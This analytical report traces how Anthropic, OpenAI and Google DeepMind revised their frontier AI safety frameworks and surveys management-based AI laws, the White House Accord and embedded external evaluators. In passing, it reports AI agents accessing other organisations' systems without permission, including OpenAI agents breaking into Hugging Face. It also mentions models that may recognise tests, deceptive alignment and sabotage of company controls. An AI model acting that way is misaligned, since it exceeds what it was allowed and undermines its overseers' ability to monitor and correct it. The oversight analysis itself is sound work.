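Anthropic's first policy required new tests whenever a model's effective compute had grown fourfold, even during training. Effective compute is roughly the amount of compute a model would have needed if training methods had never improved. If a developer uses twice as many operations and better methods make each one achieve twice as much, effective compute quadruples, while the number of operations, which is the measure used in AI laws, only doubles.

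Anthropic paired this trigger with a safety margin. It wanted its tests to flag a model while the model's effective compute was still a factor of six below the dangerous level. A model that narrowly avoided being flagged at one test would have grown at most fourfold in effective compute by the next, which left a factor of 1.5 for training that continued while the tests ran.

The other two companies chose different multiples. OpenAI's trial framework called for tests after any increase of more than twofold, and Google DeepMind (2024) aimed to test after every sixfold increase and every three months of fine-tuning. If effective compute grows by a factor g each year, then

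months between tests = 12 × ln(multiple) ÷ ln(g)

In an example in Anthropic's current policy, compute and efficiency each triple in a year, so g = 3 × 3 = 9. Doubling the pace of progress would fit two years of growth into one, raising the yearly growth factor to 9 × 9 = 81.

| Multiple that triggers a test | Months between tests at 9 times a year | Months between tests at 81 times a year |
|---:|---:|---:|
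| 2 (OpenAI) | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 4 (Anthropic) | 7.6 | 3.8 |
| 6 (DeepMind) | 9.8 | 4.9 |

Unlike tests at a fixed interval, tests triggered by a set multiple of effective compute come closer together when progress speeds up. With a test every six months, effective compute would grow threefold between tests at the normal pace. At the doubled pace it would grow ninefold, which is more than Anthropic's original margin.

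Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024), the first rewrite, doubled the calendar interval to six months and dropped the sixfold margin. In its record of past updates, Anthropic (2026) explains that the shorter interval had led to rushed work and that its latest tests had finished three days late. It also concedes that it had not explicitly designed its tests in one domain to establish the margin, because its methods couldn't predict such margins with confidence. Anthropic therefore could not check this precise margin even when the clause was new. The longer interval modestly weakened the policy, although it may well have produced better tests.

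The trigger based on a fourfold increase in effective compute lasted longer. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still used it, along with a second trigger for every six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods. Anthropic based the second trigger on time because it had no way to measure those improvements. Its first policy had suggested estimating effective compute from loss, which misses much of what reinforcement learning adds to a model's capabilities. As developers relied more on reinforcement learning, the fourfold trigger would have captured less of their progress.

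The current policy has no multiple. Anthropic must publish a Risk Report, which assesses the dangers of its models, every three to six months, and a separate analysis when it releases a model it judges significantly more capable than those it has analysed. This wording can cover any kind of progress, but outsiders can't check compliance by calculation. Changes in the technology had made the old trigger partly outdated, but the new one is also looser.

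OpenAI made a similar change. Its framework now applies to any new or updated deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold, including new features that make old evidence inapplicable. DeepMind says it now aims to detect dangerous capability levels throughout a model's life.

### Tests that models outgrew

Anthropic's first policy also gave five sample tasks for judging whether a model might be able to survive and spread by itself. One was to add a feature to Flask, a common tool for building websites, and another was to retrain MPT-7B-Instruct, a small open model, so that it insulted anyone who asked about its birthday. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and passing half the tasks triggered stronger safeguards.

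This was a cautious rule. If a model had a one-in-ten chance on each independent try, it would pass a given task with probability

1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65

and would pass at least three of the five about 77 percent of the time.

Anthropic called the tasks placeholders and expected them to change. It later replaced them in practice, then realised that its policy could be read as requiring a formal amendment first. The 2024 rewrite names no fixed tests and requires an argument that the model is far enough below each threshold. The old tasks are the clearest example in the table of a clause becoming obsolete, because their details depended on particular software and on what models could do in 2023.

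But the rewrite also meant that a model reaching this level of autonomy no longer automatically triggered stronger safeguards, only further testing and faster preparation. Anthropic explained that it now believed these abilities didn't warrant the stronger safeguards. The changelog gives only this conclusion, so an outsider can't tell whether the change reflects better knowledge or a preference for a more convenient threshold.

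Later tests also became less informative. Announcing the 2026 rewrite, Anthropic (2026) reports that its models now pass most of the biology tests that are quick and easy to run. Failing such a test would be good evidence that a model is safe, but passing doesn't establish that it is dangerous. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.

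Under the 2025 policy, if Anthropic couldn't show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it had to act as though the model had crossed it. This put the burden of proof on the developer, and that burden becomes harder to meet as the tests become less informative. On 10 February 2026 Anthropic wrote that it was getting harder to rule out that its models had reached the threshold for doing an entry-level researcher's job. Two weeks later it published the rewrite, and the current policy has no such threshold.

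The tests had lost much of their value, but the rule about doubt still worked because it required caution when the tests were inconclusive. Dropping the rule therefore looks more like weakening the framework than removing an obsolete clause. Anthropic did keep some of the rule's substance, because it had separately promised to report on the risk of sabotage by its most capable models, whether or not they crossed the threshold.

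### A threshold revised three times in five months

Anthropic kept a higher threshold for AI research but has had trouble defining it. Version 3.0 of its policy, from February 2026, described it as compressing two years of progress into one. Readers could take that to mean either twice as much progress or researchers who are twice as productive, so in April Anthropic specified that it meant twice as much progress.

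In July, Anthropic also settled how the threshold applies when AI tools only keep progress from slowing. Suppose effective compute had been growing ninefold a year and would have slowed to threefold without AI tools. If the tools keep it at ninefold, they have doubled the pace relative to what it would have been. This still doesn't meet the threshold under the July wording, which also requires progress to be twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much. Anthropic reasons that a steady pace gives less cause to expect runaway acceleration. The argument is coherent, but the revision also makes the threshold harder to reach.

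It took effect on 8 July. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) examined Anthropic's models as of 15 July. METR agreed that they posed a low risk of catastrophe, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

According to Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, Anthropic then announced in an investor filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models. A day earlier, the company had written that its newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain about this. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the earlier one concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research.

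By then, the consequences of crossing the threshold had changed. Under the 2025 policy, a model that dramatically accelerated AI progress would have required at least enough security to stop state-level attackers from stealing it. The current policy recommends that the whole industry adopt something similar. Anthropic itself plans to carry out ambitious security research, monitor its development work closely and publish its findings for outside review.

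### Security and a footnote

Anthropic's first policy listed security measures such as visitor logs, disk encryption and staff training. It also said that non-state attackers should be unlikely to be able to steal a dangerous model's weights, and that states should be unable to do so without significant expense. In 2024 Anthropic dropped the list so that it could adapt its methods, but kept a version of these security goals. It separately published a long account of its planned controls, which it described as non-binding.

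Disk encryption was still useful despite new technology. The list was incomplete, and some items would have needed updating, but an auditor could have checked many of them. Anthropic replaced the list with a standard that allows better methods but depends more on judgement.

In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its security standard by amending a footnote. The policy had excluded only highly sophisticated insiders working for a state from the threats it covered, and the amendment extended the exclusion to all sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger from biological misuse came from large numbers of people getting around a model's safeguards, which was more likely to happen through clever prompts than through theft. In its view, employees added little to the risk because few of them could steal a model.

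Anthropic put the standard into effect that same month. The public record doesn't show whether the company had learned something about the threat, would otherwise have missed its own standard, or both.

The safeguards against misuse changed less. Originally, they had to keep experts from getting significant help from the model even after dozens of hours on each dangerous topic. Anthropic now promises continued testing, other protections, and filters at least as robust as its first "Constitutional Classifiers", which are AI systems that screen requests and answers. It credits the policy with pushing it to develop such filters. But a fixed baseline could become too weak as attackers improve, and Anthropic expects to keep achieving the broader result but does not guarantee it.

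### The promise to pause

In 2023 Anthropic promised to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build stronger models exceeded its ability to make them safe, and to manage its finances so that it could afford to stop. The policy allowed these restrictions to be loosened substantially only in an extreme emergency, such as a rogue state recklessly approaching a global catastrophe.

Anthropic's current policy requires a delay in two scenarios. In the first, Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match its most capable model. It must then delay as needed to make a strong case that the risk is contained, for as long as it keeps a significant lead. In the second, it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the risk, and it must delay as needed to match their safeguards. Neither scenario applies if a rival is close behind and is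 careless, or if Anthropic doesn't know how careful that rival is, which is probably the usual situation in a close race.

Anthropic attributes the change to competition. It argues that if it stopped alone, less careful developers might set the pace of development, and it would no longer be able to do safety research on the most advanced models. It also says that the political climate had turned against regulation, and cites the research organisation RAND's finding that the highest grade of protection for model weights is "currently not possible".

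Anthropic had originally promised to wait if safeguards weren't ready, which covered the situation in the last point, where nobody can meet the requirement. The promise was therefore not obsolete for newer models, though keeping it had become more likely to disadvantage Anthropic. A footnote in the first policy had also rejected part of the later reasoning, explaining that other companies' dangerous models would not make Anthropic's acceptable.

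Judging by Anthropic's own account, this clause was weakened. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an outside analysis by a research organisation, similarly describes the original commitment as one to pause development and deployment if adequate protections weren't ready. Weakening it may still have been the right decision, since a pause might let a worse-behaved rival take the lead. Anthropic could instead have defined the higher standards so loosely that it could always comply, but it rejected that option as contrary to the policy's spirit.

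A developer can still do more than its policy requires. *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that on 30 November 2026 the company paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, still considers a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he calls for slower progress and for laws that include speed limits on self-improving AI. Such laws would also bind rivals, which would address the company's main objection to its old promise.

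### OpenAI's room for judgement

OpenAI's trial framework graded dangers as low, medium, high or critical, and the company could release a model only if every danger was medium or lower after safeguards. The 2025 version requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents this as a stronger requirement with clearer guidance.

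*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, an outside critique, agrees that the new structure is more sensible but concludes that the framework isn't much of a commitment, because it generally doesn't state how confident OpenAI must be that its safeguards work. The old grades also left a lot to judgement, so it's unclear from the record how much stricter they would have been in practice.

Another new provision lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* interprets this as a response to growing competitive pressure. OpenAI says it would first confirm that the risks had changed, announce the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. The exception is narrower than Anthropic's, but it also makes OpenAI's safety standard depend on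 its rivals' conduct.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI disclosed that it could not rule out critical hacking ability, the highest grade, in Astra, which was then an upcoming model. The threshold's wording had lasted long enough for a model to approach it, so the protection it now gives depends largely on what OpenAI accepts as sufficient.

### Dangers added and dropped

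OpenAI also stopped tracking persuasion, the danger that a model could change almost anyone's beliefs or behaviour. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger must now be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible for OpenAI to track it. OpenAI decided that persuasion didn't qualify. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this unconvincing. He accepts that society must do part of the work to resist persuasive AI, but thinks OpenAI must still do its share.

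Five months later, Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced that the third version of DeepMind's framework would cover more dangers, including harmful manipulation. Two leading developers with access to similar technology had reached opposite conclusions in the same year, so it is hard to argue that technical change had made the topic obsolete. The companies may have disagreed about the evidence, about what belongs in a framework for severe harm, or about how much they were willing to promise.

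DeepMind had already added deceptive alignment, in which a model only appears to share its developer's aims, to the second version of its framework in February 2025. The current version, the *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), merges the treatment of misalignment with that of AI research. The outside review *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls it an improvement, particularly because of a new set of capability levels and a stronger security standard. It also says that the new governance section is thin and that the framework still depends on internal judgement. DeepMind published this update without a press release, unlike its earlier ones, so there is less official explanation to weigh against the criticism.

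### Wider coverage of internal use

Internal use is the clearest case of a commitment that grew. Anthropic's first policy already required the company to log how employees used its more dangerous models, keep the logs for at least 30 days, and monitor them for harmful use or unexpected model actions. The 2024 rewrite relaxed one part by accepting access controls and monitoring for internal use instead of the expert testing required for general release.

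Since then, models have changed from chat programs into agents that write code and take long series of actions. A developer may use a model for months before customers can, and the model can affect how the developer trains and tests its successors. Anthropic now plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for suspicious behaviour by staff or models. Its Risk Reports must cover unreleased models that could pose significantly greater risks, including any that carry out large-scale research autonomously.

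OpenAI's revision also gives much more attention to misaligned models inside the company. The critic who doubted its overall commitment called this a big improvement on the old framework's single sentence about alignment, but found the proposed safeguards inadequate.

Here the developers extended their rules' coverage of internal models after the technology exposed a gap. But the logging project belongs to Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap, whose goals the company describes as public targets rather than hard commitments. In July 2026 the company also reduced the required audience for completely unredacted Risk Reports from all regular staff to at least 200 employees, citing its growth and the sensitivity of some information.

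### Did the specific clauses go first?

Anthropic's prescriptive clauses mostly lasted less time than its other commitments. The 2024 rewrite, 13 months after the first policy, removed or relaxed the three-month interval, the sixfold margin, the sample tasks, a rule about spending 1 percent of compute on bringing out a model's abilities, and the detailed list of safeguards. The promise to pause lasted 29 months, and the threshold for models that help people with basic training make weapons is still in place. The fourfold trigger is an exception, because it was prescriptive but also lasted 29 months.

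OpenAI's record fits this pattern less well. In its first revision, OpenAI removed the twofold trigger, but it also removed persuasion, a broad category of harm that didn't depend on any particular technology.

Even for Anthropic, the order doesn't prove that technology was responsible. Only the sample tasks had clearly gone out of date by 2024. The sixfold margin had never been measurable, and the three-month interval strained staff. Precise clauses also make small breaches visible. Anthropic could report being three days late because its policy named a number of months, and one lesson it drew from the experience was that it needed more flexibility. A vaguer clause might have gone out of date just as quickly without producing a breach to report.

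By contrast, several broad descriptions of harm kept much of their wording but changed in meaning. In 2023 Anthropic's examples of catastrophic harm were thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The current policy still addresses "catastrophic risk", but its examples are threats to humanity's existence and the fundamental destabilisation of global systems. A disaster that kills 5,000 people would clearly fit the 2023 description but might not fit the current one. Anthropic deals with legal definitions, such as California's, in separate documents.

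The weapons threshold changed in a similar way. In 2025 it covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Most of the wording is the same today, but it mentions only chemical and biological weapons. The changelog gives no separate reason for this, so it could reflect a judgement about where AI adds most to the danger or just be a narrower commitment. The security footnote is a third example.

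Broad promises survived revision less well than broad descriptions. Anthropic openly made substantive changes to both its promise to pause and its duty to keep risk at acceptable levels. Both were worded broadly enough to apply to any future model, but that did not protect them when the company changed what it was prepared to do alone.

### Three companies over three years

These patterns come from a small and uneven sample of three developers, too few to represent the twelve that METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts as having such frameworks. The three aren't independent either, since Anthropic reports that OpenAI and DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within months of its own.

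Anthropic accounts for most of the table because it revises its framework often and explains the changes. A company that changed its practice without changing its text would look more stable. The stated reasons also come from the developers, who benefit from looser commitments. When a technical reason supports a revision that is also convenient for the developer, it can be impossible to tell whether the reason is sincere.

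Three years is a short time for judging how institutions behave, even though AI models change a lot in that time. OpenAI has replaced its framework only once, and OpenAI (2026) still calls the framework the foundation of its approach to severe risks. Some of the thresholds have only recently begun to matter, so there is little evidence yet of what developers do when a clause written years earlier requires a large sacrifice.

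## Management-based rules for AI: the legal argument and its adoption

When Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, a developer could ignore its own framework or replace it with a weaker one without breaking any law written for AI. California and New York have since passed laws that require the largest developers to write, publish and carry out a framework, and the European Union imposes similar duties. These laws let each company decide most of what its framework contains, so they are largely management-based standards, the form that Coglianese and Crum think suits AI best.

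### The argument for leashes

Coglianese and Crum argue that every rule generalises, so specific rules work best when regulators are dealing with similar products, a stable set of problems, and causes they understand.

In their view, AI doesn't fit this description. A tool that looks for skin cancer has little in common with one that recommends films, and people use general-purpose language models for jobs the developers never planned. Even tools for the same job can differ in architecture and data, and changes to the training setup can greatly change their results. The harms vary too. In Arizona in 2018, a self-driving test car killed a woman crossing the road. Amazon gave up an experimental hiring program because it favoured men. Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology have catalogued more than 1,000 AI risks.

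Coglianese and Crum conclude that no single design standard or performance test could cover AI. Rejecting a single performance test is the bolder conclusion, because requiring measured results is the usual remedy when technology makes rules outdated. They argue that the outputs a regulator should worry about are often too numerous, too hard to define or practically impossible for an outsider to monitor. Developers may also know far more than the regulator.

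A fixed rule can worsen the problem it is meant to prevent. Suppose a law forbids developers from using any data on race. A model can still discriminate by relying on postcodes, which often correlate with race, and the developer may no longer have the data it needs to detect the discrimination.

Coglianese and Crum compare such rules to guardrails, which keep cars on a road that has already been mapped. They prefer management-based regulation, which they call a "leash". A firm would document what its system is for, identify how it could fail or cause harm, test it, act on the results and then repeat the process. The regulator could demand more of riskier systems. For instance, if a training method was known to leak private information, the law might require more frequent monitoring or official approval of the firm's plan. Unlike a guardrail, a leash needs someone to hold it, so they want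 continuing oversight within the firm and by the regulator.

They concede that a performance test may still be reasonable where AI does a narrow, well-defined job. An AI-assisted braking system, for example, should pass the same test as any other brakes. They also accept that lawmakers can add prescriptive rules for specific problems with an obvious remedy. For example, the law might require a chatbot to give details of a crisis line when someone asks it how to harm themselves. The firm would still have to look for problems that no such rule covers.

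These concessions may apply to more cases than Coglianese and Crum suggest. The software in the Arizona car detected the woman 5.6 seconds before the crash but couldn't tell what she was or whether she would cross its path. Coglianese and Crum speculate that an outside reviewer of the company's plan might have asked for more testing at night. But a regulator could also have required such cars to stop for a pedestrian on an unlit road, which is a performance test for a narrow use. Some dangers from general-purpose models, such as help with building a biological weapon, are also narrow enough to describe. The argument from variety is most convincing for dangers that nobody has thought to list.

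### Principles first, rules later

In *From Principles to Rules*, Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) also want to give developers a lot of freedom at first, but expect the law to become more specific over time. They describe a spectrum from principles, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", to rules, such as a requirement to test for dangerous abilities by a set protocol. A principle this broad resembles a general duty, though developers could comply with it by running a good safety framework.

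They recommend that lawmakers start with principles, have regulators and independent experts closely monitor how developers comply, and urgently build up the regulator's expertise. Developers might have to submit a safety case before releasing a model, as operators do for British offshore platforms, and some regulators might work permanently in developers' offices. As good practice emerges, regulators could turn more of it into rules.

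Schuett and colleagues think lawmakers can already list the kinds of information that developers must report, but would leave the choice of safeguards against misuse open because the techniques keep changing. Developers had mostly trained models on human feedback to refuse harmful requests, but newer research suggested that altering how a model represents harmful behaviour internally may work better. A standards body could instead set a performance standard that requires a certain level of resistance to attempts to get around the safeguards.

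The recommendations depend on seven assumptions. Nobody understands the risks well, and they change quickly. Safety practices are immature. Developers are best placed to improve those practices, but their incentives differ from the public interest. Regulators lack expertise and information, though they can judge a company's practices more easily than they could prescribe them. Finally, the few companies involved are rich enough to cope with legal uncertainty.

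Schuett and colleagues accept that more detailed rules might be better if any of these assumptions is wrong. Such rules might suit a field where adequate safety measures exist and officials can write them down, where developers are no better than others at improving those measures, and where legal certainty is a main goal. They didn't think this described AI in 2024. They also point out that US nuclear regulation developed in the opposite direction, starting with concrete rules written by the government's own experts and later moving towards principles.

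Judging practices is probably easier than prescribing them when there is only one plan to judge. But a regulator writes a rule once, while it has to judge every company's plan and every revision, and pipeline regulators have found such audits slow even in a mature industry. As Schuett and colleagues admit, a company that cares too little about safety may exploit a vague principle, but it may also obey a precise rule to the letter and ignore its purpose.

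### What is fixed and what the developer decides

*Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, compares nine bills, laws and voluntary commitments on advanced AI. Under all nine, developers are expected to write a safety framework, publish at least part of it, assess their models' risks and reduce them. The table covers three of the legal regimes, along with the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a voluntary agreement from September 2026.

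| Rules | What is fixed | What the developer decides |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | Duties to evaluate models, reduce serious risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity; the Code adds outside evaluation, with exceptions | Whether to sign the Code; most test methods, risk thresholds and safeguards |
| California's SB 53 | A published framework; incident reports within 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in imminent danger; whistleblower protection | Tests, thresholds and safeguards; whether to use an outside evaluator |
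| New York's RAISE Act | A published framework; incident reports within 72 hours | Tests, thresholds and safeguards; whether to use an outside evaluator |
| White House Accord | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee | What the controls are, what standard they must meet and who the auditor is |

The AI Act states its duties for the most advanced models in broad terms and leaves the details to the voluntary Code of Practice. Under the Code, a developer must use outside evaluators unless its model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find suitable experts. The reporting rules are more exact. A company has two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and fifteen for other harm to people's health, rights or property, or to the environment.

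California legislators added an outside evaluation requirement to SB 53 in July 2025 and removed it from the final bill. An early version of New York's RAISE Act had one too, but it met fierce opposition and the signed law leaves it out. Both laws now require developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator. Illinois kept the requirement in its law, SB 315.

California and New York require firms to plan but make outside evaluation optional, although officials can still enforce the law themselves. The lack of mandatory outside evaluation is a serious gap if Coglianese and Crum are right about how management-based regulation works. They warn that without continuing oversight, firms may write the required plans "in the most pro forma manner", and they consider some form of auditing necessary.

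Legislators avoided some wording that would probably have aged badly. A draft of RAISE covered distilled models (small models trained on the outputs of larger ones) if the computing used to make them cost at least $5 million. CSIS links this provision to concern about DeepSeek-R1, an inexpensive Chinese model, and notes that the draft would not have covered a small, dangerous model made by another technique. The final law doesn't mention distillation.

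### The Accord's deadlines

The White House Accord has even less fixed content. President Trump and the heads of six AI companies signed the two-page document on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the accord creates no new legal requirements, though it allows that the government might eventually make the measures law. Trump called the accord morally binding.

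*Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters report in The Jerusalem Post, gives the deadlines the companies agreed to on 3 December. By 31 December 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX are each to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce how they will introduce controls on their models. By 31 January 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they will aim to have an independent board committee review compliance. Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

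Checking whether a company has hired an auditor is much easier than specifying what the auditor should look for. The Accord's text, as quoted in Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026), calls for an assessment of whether the controls "are operating as intended". The company decides what its controls are intended to do, so weak controls could pass if they work as designed. The timetable also lets a company hire its auditor a month before it has any minimum standards to audit.

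One part of the Accord comes closer to requiring a result, as it says companies must ensure that their models "do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways". This responds to a real problem, since Anthropic had reported four cases in which its models got into other organisations' systems without permission, and OpenAI and Meta had disclosed incidents of their own. The wording could apply to any future model, but the Accord sets no test for compliance and no penalty for breaches.

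### A plan that can't fail

Suppose one developer promises to delay a release if outside experts can get serious help with a weapon from its model within 40 hours. Another promises that its safety team will consider the risk of weapons before each release. Each developer follows its plan if it keeps its promise. The second plan will probably never go out of date, because it requires so little.

Defining a few terms in law can help. SB 53 and RAISE define a catastrophe as an incident with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. A company can change its own examples of catastrophic harm, as Anthropic has, without changing the legal definition. The thresholds apply regardless of how a model is built, but they don't determine how hard a developer must work to prevent such an incident.

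In August 2026, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) argued for stronger minimum requirements in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*. It proposed that developers keep writing their own frameworks, but that a federal regulator decide what counts as adequate. After receiving the first frameworks, the regulator would set minimum standards and update them regularly. Developers could contribute evidence, but the government would have the final say.

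Every framework would have to cover five kinds of danger, including cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. The regulator could add to this list but not remove from it. Under such a law, OpenAI could have changed how it handled persuasion in 2025, but probably couldn't have dropped the subject. The regulator could relax technical requirements as safety science improved, as long as the public's margin of safety didn't fall below the previous round's level.

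That last condition would stop developers from weakening their commitments one revision at a time, but it requires someone to measure the safety margin. Anthropic once set itself a precise margin and found that its methods couldn't confirm it. When old tests stop working, a regulator may be unable to tell whether new safeguards protect the public better or worse than the old ones.

ARI also worries that AI could progress faster than any fixed schedule allows for, particularly once AI does much of the research. Its proposed law would therefore require developers to report every three months on how far they had automated their research, and within four business days of any major change. In an emergency, the government could stop a model's development or use for 72 hours, after which it would need to go to court. The law would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

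### Do regulators know enough?

One objection is that officials don't know enough to write good minimum standards. Schuett and colleagues warned in 2024 that prescribing particular safety practices too early might restrict useful work without making AI safe. If the government required a weak test, companies might stop looking for a better one.

ARI's proposal partly addresses this, because the regulator could learn from the best practice already in use. If one developer has shown that a safeguard works, officials need only recognise it and decide whether others should match it, which is the kind of judgement that Schuett and colleagues think regulators can make. This works less well when no company has a good solution. ARI would let the regulator demand more than the industry has achieved, but doing so requires the knowledge that critics say regulators lack. Developers might also publish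 less about their best safeguards if those could become compulsory, although some would presumably welcome having their rivals bound by the same rules.

CSIS reports that the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already has agreements to test models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI before release. But testing a model requires different skills from judging whether a company's safeguards and staff will cope with any problems found in testing.

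ARI similarly distinguishes between checking whether a developer followed its framework and checking whether the framework was good enough. It would eventually let accredited private firms help with the first check, but never the second. The government would do all the examinations at first, because ARI sees no healthy market of private verifiers yet. If one developed, the government would handle the verifiers' fees, limit how much they could earn from any one developer, and eventually choose one of the two verifiers for each type of risk. These rules would make it harder for AI developers to shop around for verifiers, as builders in New Zealand could with private certifiers.

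### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

Companies have begun to arrange outside scrutiny without waiting for such a law. In September 2026, Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's, and Sam Altman made a similar pledge for OpenAI. The evaluators would examine training and internal procedures as well as finished models.

Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, explains why this matters in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model can do harm inside the company long before release, its safety depends partly on how well the company monitors it, and it may recognise when it is being tested. Apollo argues that testing finished models could not have caught the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, because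 the problem arose earlier in development. The reasoning is sound, although Apollo has an interest in the conclusion because it does such evaluations.

Anthropic acted first, announcing in October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had started to receive employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto its publications. But the company can require the team to remove some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

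Early results show both the value and the limits of this arrangement. When METR publicly disagreed with Anthropic about the early warning threshold, its opinion carried more weight than an ordinary outsider's because it had access to a private version of the company's risk report and a lot of other internal data.

But readers can't check much of the reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was protecting information that could help other developers advance faster, a reasonable concern that also serves its commercial interests. METR could still publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing. However, it reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the public has to rely on METR's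 judgement where that judgement was hardest to make.

OpenAI's arrangements are narrower. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four groups: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months examining whether models try to undermine the company's controls. The team's access is limited to an agreed scope, and Apollo may explain those limits publicly. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own alignment tests.

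NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found this much more restrictive than the "employee level" access Altman had promised. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) praises the choice of evaluators and agrees that the programme falls short of Altman's pledge, but thinks it may well satisfy the White House Accord. If so, the Accord's requirements are weaker than what OpenAI had already offered.

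Independence is another problem. Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and is too close to the company. METR has disclosed that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges points out that the rules for financial auditors would treat many such relationships as conflicts of interest. But few people understand advanced AI well enough to evaluate it, and many of them know each other, so requiring complete independence now might mean using less capable evaluators.

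Even a fully independent METR would lack a regulator's power. Amodei compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but bank supervisors represent a government that can order changes. Gyges notes that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has over it. Anthropic can also carry on after METR reports that a safeguard is inadequate.

The OpenAI reviews are also limited to six weeks for Transluce and four months for Apollo. If OpenAI adopts a new training method after that, the findings may no longer apply, and the company will decide whether to invite the reviewers back.

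## One AI commitment written in four forms

A change of model can make an outside review out of date, and it can do the same to the promise that the reviewers are checking. Much depends on how the promise is written. Take a single aim, that an AI model should not give an untrained person serious help towards a biological weapon. A developer or legislator could express it in any of the four forms:

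| Form | Wording |
|---|---|
| Prescriptive | We will run Filter A on every request and answer in our chat product. |
| Performance | We will release a model only if a controlled trial shows that novices who use it are no more than twice as likely to complete a set of laboratory tasks as novices with the internet alone. |
| Management-based | Before each release, we will assess every route by which the model could give such help, control the risks we find and have outside experts review our work. |
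| General duty | If our model gives such help and harm follows, we will pay for the harm. |

These four wordings are invented. The comparison below is based on what each text would require after a change in the technology, not on observations of developers following the rules.

### What the trial would have to show

Researchers have already run a trial much like the performance version, which is the hardest to picture. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with either the internet alone or the internet plus leading AI models. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. The ratio of the completion rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent range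 of 0.24 to 2.62.

Whether these models would pass depends on the burden of proof. If critics had to show that AI more than doubled the success rate, the models would pass easily. The wording above requires the developer to show that it didn't, and the range extends beyond 2, so they would fail. A bigger trial would narrow the range. The number of people needed in each group is roughly

n ≈ 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × (1 − p) ÷ (p × (ln 2)²)

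Here p is the share who succeed without AI, about 6 percent. The 1.96 corresponds to the 95 percent range, and the 0.84 sets an 80 percent chance of passing for a model that makes no difference. The answer is about 510 people per group, nearly seven times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. Easier tasks would reduce the number needed, because more people would complete them, but they might be a worse proxy for the danger.

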